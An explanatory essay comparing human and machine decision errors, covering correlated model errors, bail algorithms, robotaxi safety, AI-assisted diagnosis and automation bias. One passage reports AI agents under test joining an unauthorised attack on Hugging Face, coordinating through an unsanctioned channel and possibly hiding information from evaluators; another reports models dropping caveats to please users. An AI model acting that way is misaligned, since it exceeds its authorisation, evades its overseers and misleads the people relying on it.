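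Official tests show that facial recognition errors can vary widely by race. The trade publication DIGIT reports false-positive rates of 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return somebody else's face about 550 times if the people were Black and 4 times if they were white. The Home Office's headline figure of over 99 per cent does not include these errors, because it measures only how often the software finds the right face when that face is in the database. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says that the testers found significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.8, but the authorities refuse to disclose which threshold officers now use.

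The Home Office defends the system by saying that a match is only a lead, which a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. Some of the leads that forces complained about losing were the false ones that the chiefs wanted to remove, which weakens the complaint.

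Finally, someone may use a sound output for a purpose it doesn't suit. SAVE is also an example of this. Fair Elections Center, an advocacy group, notes that the tool was originally designed to verify the citizenship of people applying for certain public benefits, not to investigate registered voters. As CBPP explains, a Social Security record that lists someone as a citizen is useful proof of citizenship, for example for a Medicaid application. A record that does not list someone as a citizen is poor proof that they are foreign, so the same database can work well for granting benefits and badly for removing voters. A benefits applicant who has to show other papers also knows that something is wrong, whereas a voter may find out much later.

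### One fault, many decisions

Unlike a clerk's typing mistake, these faults recur in every case that triggers them. The resulting errors are correlated and can be far more dangerous than one would expect from their average number.

If an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, it will make 100 errors a year on average. The standard deviation (roughly, how far the yearly total typically falls from the average) is about 10, so nearly every year will bring between 70 and 130 errors. If one program makes all the decisions instead, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, the average is still 100 errors a year. But about 99 years in 100 will have no errors, and in the remaining year all 10,000 decisions will be wrong, which gives a standard deviation of about 995.

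Both cases follow from one formula:

SD = √(*N* *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

*N* is the number of decisions and *p* is the probability that any one of them is wrong. *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between errors in two different decisions. It is 0 if an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding these up and taking the square root gives the formula. The results for the office above are as follows.

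| Correlation *ρ* | Average errors a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 704 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice by comparing a few hundred cases, but it makes the spread ten times wider because the office has almost 100 million ordered pairs of decisions, and each pair adds a little.

Correlation can also raise the average harm, because appeals and other checks have limited capacity. If an appeals board can correct 200 wrong decisions a year, it will correct practically all of the independent errors. In the year of the shared fault, it corrects 200 and leaves 9,800, an average of 98 uncorrected errors a year over a century. The failure rate is the same, but the share of failures not caught in time rises from almost nothing to 98 per cent. People should notice a shared fault sooner,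 and a single repair can fix it, but these advantages disappear if officials dismiss the complaints, as they did for years with the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software and Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models to catch one another's errors helps less when those errors are correlated. This follows from the formula, which also applies when *N* models judge a single case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses an equivalent expression to explain why adding voters with correlated errors does not make a majority vote steadily more reliable.

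Asking the same model again helps least. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured repeated runs of a single model on approve-or-reject tasks and found a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 in the estimated scores behind the decisions. A majority vote of three runs barely reduced the losses. Because the correlations are for scores rather than decisions, they can't be used directly as *ρ* in the formula.

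Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

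Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right over 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong in 8 per cent of cases, that correlation means both are wrong about 48 times in 1,000, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent. Across all the leading models tested, the correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which suggests that hard questions alone don't explain the shared errors.

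The same experiment shows how a more diverse panel can be less accurate. The errors of leading models and small open models were barely correlated (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of the three leading models was right in 93.3 per cent of cases, while a mixed panel of eleven, whose errors were more independent, was right in 91.5 per cent.

Manrique and colleagues found much the same in Colombian law. When models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, though the study gives no chance level. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, compared with about 75 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best. If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, their vote would have been right roughly 98 per cent of the time.

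*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports the lowest figures. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement on wrong answers and 1 means complete agreement, groups of model pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17. But the chance level already accounts for wrong answers that attract most models, so the figures measure only how much two models agree beyond what those common errors would produce. This is the right measure for choosing the most independent pair from a set of models, but it understates the risk to a person whose case would mislead nearly all of them.

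A job applicant whom one language model wrongly rejects may also be more likely to be rejected by other firms' models, so applying to many firms may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

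### People fail together too

Human errors also correlate when they share a cause. Orders, common training and a shared ideology can lead thousands of officials to do the same wrong thing, and the deportations that Eichmann organised depended on all three. In the milder example of the police threshold, a few chiefs made one decision that governed every search. Comparing a single program with a crowd of independent people therefore makes the people look better than they are.

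*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares how strongly forecasting errors correlate among models and among people. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who independently answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors. The human range is also weak evidence about clerks or soldiers under one command, because they do not decide separately.

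Spiro found some evidence that the models took their biases from people. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas already followed nearly the same pattern as the models' errors. This evidence is weak at best because there were only five areas to compare.

The more important difference is that people under the same orders can still disagree, as the Soviet command centres did over the false combat alert, and one refusal can encourage others, as it did in Milgram's laboratory. Copies of one program that receive the same input are unlikely to produce different outputs unless somebody has built in a separate check.

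### What language models add

Older decision software usually produces a score or a category. A language model writes prose, which readers normally judge partly by how well it reads. That was reasonable when writing a fluent legal opinion took some knowledge of the law.

In the Colombian study, no model scored above about 0.45 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 737 questions that required a written answer. The score measures how closely an answer's content agrees with an expert's answer, not the share of answers that were right. Models that scored higher on a separate measure of how directly they addressed the question tended to score lower on correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Models that can look up the law should do better, but Manrique and colleagues cite earlier tests in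 which commercial legal research tools with access to sources still gave wrong answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

A statement can also mislead by leaving out a doubt. Okumura gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics that showed a correlation but no evidence of causation. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92 to 100 per cent of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical advice. When asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, they kept the caution in only one of 200 responses. Asking the model in one sentence to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in most cases, so the models could give the warning but left it out when the user seemed to want a plan.

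Okumura regards this as a subtle form of the tendency to agree with the user and suggests that training for helpfulness may cause it, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment also included no human consultants, who might well drop the same caveat for a client who wants a plan. Human advisers also flatter their clients, but each adviser serves a limited number of them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so the same fault in an AI system can affect decisions in many places at once.

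A model also sounds much the same on every subject. Okumura points out that its tone is therefore little help to users who cannot check an answer. In the Colombian tests, average multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 81 per cent in labour law to 71 per cent in administrative and procedural law. A labour lawyer asked about a procedural point might hesitate or recommend a colleague, and the client would learn that the lawyer was less sure of the subject.

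### Whether "error" is still the right word

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised, days-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated through a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research, which also took part in the investigation, notes that nearly all the data came from a single week and that the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour.

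The definition of machine error can be stretched to cover this episode, because a wrong output caused by a wrong objective still counts as an error. Those who would call it misconduct can reply that the agents worked together outside their authorisation for days, whereas SAVE flags citizens by accident, and that people who did what the agents did would face prosecution. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot".

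A reader of that post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help it do so. On this view, the cause is again a badly chosen target, pursued by a more capable system. The word "misconduct" also implies blame, which requires some understanding of having done wrong, and nobody has shown that these agents have that understanding. Blaming them could let the company that trained and supervised them escape responsibility.

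The case against the word is stronger when it comes to blame, but people who design safeguards should plan as if the word were right. An out-of-date record does not change when someone inspects it, but an agent that treats an inspection as an obstacle to its task may find a way around it, much as the Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone. Checks designed for ordinary faults will therefore catch fewer of such an agent's failures in time, whether or not it intends anything.

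## People and machines tested on the same decisions

Milgram's volunteers and the federal citizenship tool failed at different jobs, so their failures don't show whether a person or a program would do better at either one. A fair test gives both the same cases and checks their answers against what happened. Psychologists have run such tests for most of a century, and economists, car companies and doctors have since run their own. The machines usually do at least as well as the people, but every comparison has gaps that affect how far its result can be trusted.

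### Professional judgement against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the first systematic comparison in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one study, the formulas did about as well as the professionals or better.

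*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure turns the evidence into a prediction, so the same facts always give the same answer. The procedure can be as simple as adding up points on a checklist. The methods differ only in how they combine the evidence, so a formula can also use a psychiatrist's impressions from an interview.

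*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians' were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equal. Grove and Meehl had earlier called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal or superior", which is a little strong if clinicians were substantially better in as many as one study in six. The average also combines very different tasks, from medical diagnoses to students' marks, so it is a poor guide to how the two methods compare on any one task.

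People seem to lose most of their accuracy when they put the evidence together. Kuncel (2013) notes that earlier reviews found people good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a final decision. His own analysis of hiring and university admissions found that a formula often improved predictions by more than 50 per cent, even compared with experts who knew the job. Lewis Goldberg had shown one reason for this in 1970. He built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists, because a formula applies a person's usual way of weighing the evidence consistently to every case.

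Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so overruling it is justified. But people who are free to make exceptions make far too many, and most are less justified than this one.

### Bail and the people nobody released

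In the United States, a judge often takes only a few minutes to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision rests largely on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. Researchers can check that prediction only for defendants the judge released, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done outside. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this difficulty, which researchers call the selective-labels problem.

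A program can look better than it is when outcomes are known only for the defendants judges release. Two men might have identical files, but one of them threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails him and releases the other, who behaves well. A program that uses only the files will learn from the second man that both are safe to release, and no later outcome will show that it was wrong about the first, because he was jailed.

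Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on what released defendants had done, then made use of differences in strictness between judges whose cases were assigned largely by chance. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 15 fail to return. The program picks the ten defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten had failed to return, jailing all ten would have left 80 free and 12 failures, compared with the strict judge's 15. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90.

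In the real data, stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. If they had followed the program's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing fewer than half as many additional people. Judges also released 48.5 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, although more than half of those released failed to return to court.

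This method works only for a program that jails more people than a lenient judge does. To estimate what would happen if the program ranked everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume something about the defendants whom judges had jailed but the program would release.

| Assumption about those defendants | Less crime with the same number in jail | Fewer people in jail with the same crime |
|---|---|---|
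| They would have behaved like released defendants with similar files | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Every one of them would have offended | 14.4% | 18.5% |

The second row uses a much too pessimistic assumption about the defendants, yet the program still does better than the judges. This makes it hard to attribute the result to judges seeing warning signs that were missing from the files.

"Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found that other kinds of crime would also have fallen, but a judge may care about things these measures leave out, such as whether a defendant looks after three children. The result is also a simulation. No court released anyone on the program's recommendation, and judges given a risk score can still overrule it. *Learning under selective labels* suggests filling the gaps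 in such data with decisions on which experts consistently agree. This would help where the experts are right, but it would also teach the program any mistake they all share.

Judges err partly because they are inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York study, writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, measured the differences between judges by giving 50 federal judges the same 20 case files and asking for a sentence in each. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. At least some of those judges were badly wrong by any standard, but nobody can say which ones, because no outcome proves a sentence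 correct.

Not every program clearly beats people at predicting reoffending. Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, was right 65 per cent. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports much the same result from a repeat of the experiment, but people fell further behind when they were not told after each answer whether it was correct. That version is closer to a judge's position, since judges seldom learn what happens to the people they release.

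### Driverless cars

The largest comparison is in driving, and it covers actual injuries. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its own crash figures. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

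| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The gap is narrowest for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

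The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The figures exclude motorways and are not adjusted for the time of day, though people crash more late at night. The police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, so Waymo raised the human rate for "any injury" to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower.

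Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the local drivers and would be smaller where people drive well. Its injury rate varied only between 0.52 and 0.86 across five cities, whereas the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The comparison also provides no evidence about driving in snow, because these cities get hardly any.

Outsiders have checked some of this. Waymo's crash reports are public because federal rules require them, and journals have reviewed its methods, though the company's own staff wrote most of the papers. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. It found 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models, so the advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones. Hawkins (2026) reports in The Verge that some safety advocates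 consider Waymo's data incomplete.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated for the RAND Corporation in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included an empty, stationary Waymo. The company says it has not driven enough miles to report a separate result on deaths.

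Waymo also answers the objection that cheap robotaxis will increase traffic. It says total mileage would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. This understates its case, because at 18 per cent of the human injury rate, driverless cars would have to cover more than five times the miles they replaced before they caused as many injury crashes.

Police record drunk and reckless driving, and these records are the nearest thing to a measured rate of human moral failing in any of the fields compared here. According to NHTSA, 30 per cent of US road deaths in 2023 happened in crashes with a driver over the alcohol limit, and 29 per cent in crashes that involved speeding. The two groups overlap, because many drunk drivers also speed. The misconduct did not necessarily cause the deaths, and "speeding" includes driving too fast for the conditions, which can be an honest misjudgement.

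Misbehaviour by human drivers doesn't seem to fully explain Waymo's lower rate of serious crashes. Suppose the two groups did not overlap, the same shares applied to serious injuries on city streets, and removing every such crash left the mileage unchanged. Human drivers would still have about 0.09 serious crashes per million miles, roughly eight times Waymo's rate. Most of the remaining difference would have to come from honest mistakes or from distraction, which may or may not deserve blame. Nobody has measured the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

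All of these figures describe one company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver would have known there was a person under the car. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 fine.

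Waymo's cars have serious faults as well, and every car in the fleet tends to share them. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, while human drivers managed with varying success and did not all stop.

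### Doctors, AI and doctors with AI

Medical trials can also test a third arrangement, in which a machine advises a person. In 2024 Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with either the language model GPT-4 or the usual reference works. Access to the model made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 on its own scored far higher than either group. One suggested explanation was that the doctors did not know how to prompt it well.

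Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, took this as their starting point. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and set out where the two differed. Seventy doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's opinion first, while others had to write down their own answers before seeing it. Two doctors marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. The scale gave credit for sound reasoning and sensible next steps as well as for the right diagnosis.

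| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4, 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Adapted GPT-4, AI answers first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Adapted GPT-4, doctor answers first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The adapted system clearly helped the doctors, mostly by preventing very poor answers. Even with its help, they scored no higher than the AI alone. The paper's summary gives the AI's score as 90 per cent instead of 87. The differences between the AI alone and the two groups of assisted doctors were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real difference. It could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points between the two ways of working, and the observed gap was 3.

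The two columns for working alone did not come from separate randomised groups. The score for doctors alone comes from the first attempt of those who answered before seeing the AI, so their improvement afterwards may partly reflect a second look at the case. The score for AI alone comes from 30 responses, and the markers counted the first three next steps it listed, although nobody had asked it to rank them. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result since 2024 to how they adapted the system. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed: 32 per cent of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one.

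Asking the doctor to answer first unexpectedly biased the AI toward the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had already seen them, but only 3 per cent of the time when it had not. The AI was sometimes influenced even though it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A patient in that position doesn't get a fully independent second opinion, because the doctor and the AI are likely to be wrong together.

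Advice also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12. Because the AI was usually right about these cases, the trial can't show how doctors cope with an adviser that is often wrong. Other researchers have tested that by deliberately planting wrong advice.

Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 reviews that found doctors do better on average with language models than without them. The size of the benefit varied widely in those reviews, and studies that found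 no benefit may have gone unpublished.

These trials used written cases, which may be easier than real patients for a model that learned from text. Somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which test results to include. The doctors also had no other patients waiting. But the models were versions of GPT-4, which newer systems have long since surpassed, so the scores for AI alone probably understate how well current models would do on the same cases.

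### When the pair beats the better partner

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone asked in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) whether this pattern was general. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

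When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 69 per cent. In another, on telling bird species apart, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the pair 90 per cent. People who know a subject well can apparently tell when the AI is wrong about it.

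The formula for an advised person shows why this becomes so difficult with a good machine. With *e* again for the machine's error rate, and *a* and *r* for how often the person accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice, the pair beats the machine in a yes-or-no decision only if the person corrects more errors than he introduces:

*e*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*)*r*

Rearranging this gives the condition

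(1 − *a*) / *r* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a person who reviews its advice will reduce errors only if they are more than 9 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, they must be more than 49 times as likely. A doctor who is ten times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice has excellent judgement by any normal standard, but she would improve the first machine's decisions only slightly and make the second's considerably worse.

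The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues has limits. The experiments it covers varied enormously, few put anyone's life or liberty at stake, and most predate the present generation of language models. Comparing the pair with the better partner alone is also a demanding standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine will be better at its own cases. If it picks the wrong one, using both may have been safer. But the newer medical trials fit the pattern, since none found that doctors with AI clearly beat the AI alone.

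A person and a machine can avoid the problem by dividing the cases instead of both judging every one. Everett and colleagues describe how Wilder and others (2020) trained a program to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The training aimed to make the program most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to teach it when to leave a case to them.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a division of labour between radiologists and software on about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. In the other half, software first scored the scans for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists, who also saw what the software had marked. The radiologists working with the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. This is stronger evidence than any set of written cases, although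 some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, and the trial had no group in which the software decided alone.

### Wrongdoing that accuracy does not measure

Except for the driving studies, nearly all of these studies count correct answers. The participants had little opportunity to be cruel or corrupt, and they knew that somebody was assessing their work. The doctors in the diagnostic trials, for example, did not own shares in scanning clinics that could profit from their decisions. The trials therefore measure honest human error, and may overstate how well people perform if they behave worse when unobserved.

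Court records do include misconduct, but researchers can't easily tell it from error. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took about $2.8 million from people connected with two private youth detention centres, and one of them sent children there for offences as small as mocking a school official online. The state's supreme court later threw out thousands of his decisions. In a data set like the one from New York, he would have looked like a strict judge who was bad at predicting risk. Replacing him with a program would have removed his financial motive, but the program's supplier might have had one of its own.

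Neglect is even harder to find, because it often leaves no decision to score. A doctor who never examines a patient makes no diagnosis, and the written cases begin after someone has done the examination. Crash statistics come closest to counting every kind of harm, since they include the victims of both drunk and careful drivers. However, they cover only what happens on the road, so they count the injury to the woman in San Francisco against Cruise's cars but leave out the false report that followed.

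## How automation bias arises and how it is measured

Automation bias usually begins with a machine that deserves most of the trust people give it. A pharmacist, for example, might use software that checks each prescription for dangerous drug combinations. In her first week she looks up every result herself, and the software is always right. By the third month she looks up only the unusual results, and after a year hardly any. Each check still takes three minutes, but she has less and less reason to expect an error. When the software eventually clears a dangerous combination, she dispenses the drugs without checking.

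She need not be lazy or foolish to do this. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions, she would spend 50 hours checking for every error she found, and her manager might reasonably want her to spend that time on patients. Her trust becomes a bias only when she checks less than the likely harm would justify, or ignores a warning sign. It is often hard to say when that has happened, which is one reason automation bias is difficult to measure.

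### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). In their account, people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. This fits earlier findings that people avoid mental effort where they can and work less hard when they share a task with others. Sharing a task with a machine can have the same effect.

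The early evidence came from flight simulators. In a 1992 experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, crews had to choose which of two engines to shut down based on conflicting signs. Three-quarters of the crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong one, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist, though the groups were small. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, professional pilots missed about 55 per cent of the faults that the automation failed to report. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so on such a message alone. Many also remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, so pilots may not accurately recall what they checked before an accident.

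All the pilots in the 1998 study flew with the automation, so the study could not show that the automation caused the misses. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 80 students, half of whom had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

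Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, so they noticed about 97 per cent of them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 and noticed about 59 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent, which does not match her average.) The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

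The students underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Evidently people can rely too much on a machine even when they think it is worse than it is. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. However, they reported this feeling in a questionnaire afterwards, so it may have been partly an excuse.

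### Failing to look and failing to notice

A student who obeyed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that gave people all the information. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was, and most chose the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka also found no general preference for the computer in scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor, and concluded that people who obey wrong advice have mostly failed to check it.

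Written scenarios are weak support for that conclusion, because real instruments seldom come with an exact reliability figure and pilots have other tasks. In the car and reactor scenarios, when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, students tended to prefer action, whichever source recommended it. The aid in the flight experiments consistently recommended action, so students may also have obeyed it partly because they wanted to do something.

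Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a broader account in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that failing to monitor a machine and following its wrong advice have much the same cause, the way people distribute their attention. Someone with several tasks will attend less to the one that a machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, this looks safe and the person's attention drifts further. Noticing a failure brings it back for a while.

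In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When supervising the monitor was their only job, they caught nearly all of them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias covers people who look at information without taking it in, as well as people who don't look. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some participants opened all the readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it. An audit log showing that an official opened a file is therefore not proof that she took in its contents.

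People sometimes keep examining the evidence when they have advice. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 judgements about whether aircraft would fly too close together, either alone or with a 90 per cent reliable aid. Their accuracy rose when the aid was right and fell when it was wrong. In a mathematical model that closely fitted these decisions, people still gathered evidence from the screen, but the advice held back the evidence for the opposite answer, biasing their judgement without replacing it. They may have kept looking because they had to judge every case, whereas someone supervising an automated system can go for hours without making a decision.

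### Skills that people stop using

People who supervise a machine can also lose the ability to correct it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Her response may matter more as the machine becomes more advanced.

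To take over, an operator needs the skills to diagnose the fault and to control the process by hand. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and brings the process smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that fine control suffers most. An expert who has only watched the process for years may therefore control it like a beginner when she takes over, and conditions will probably already be abnormal.

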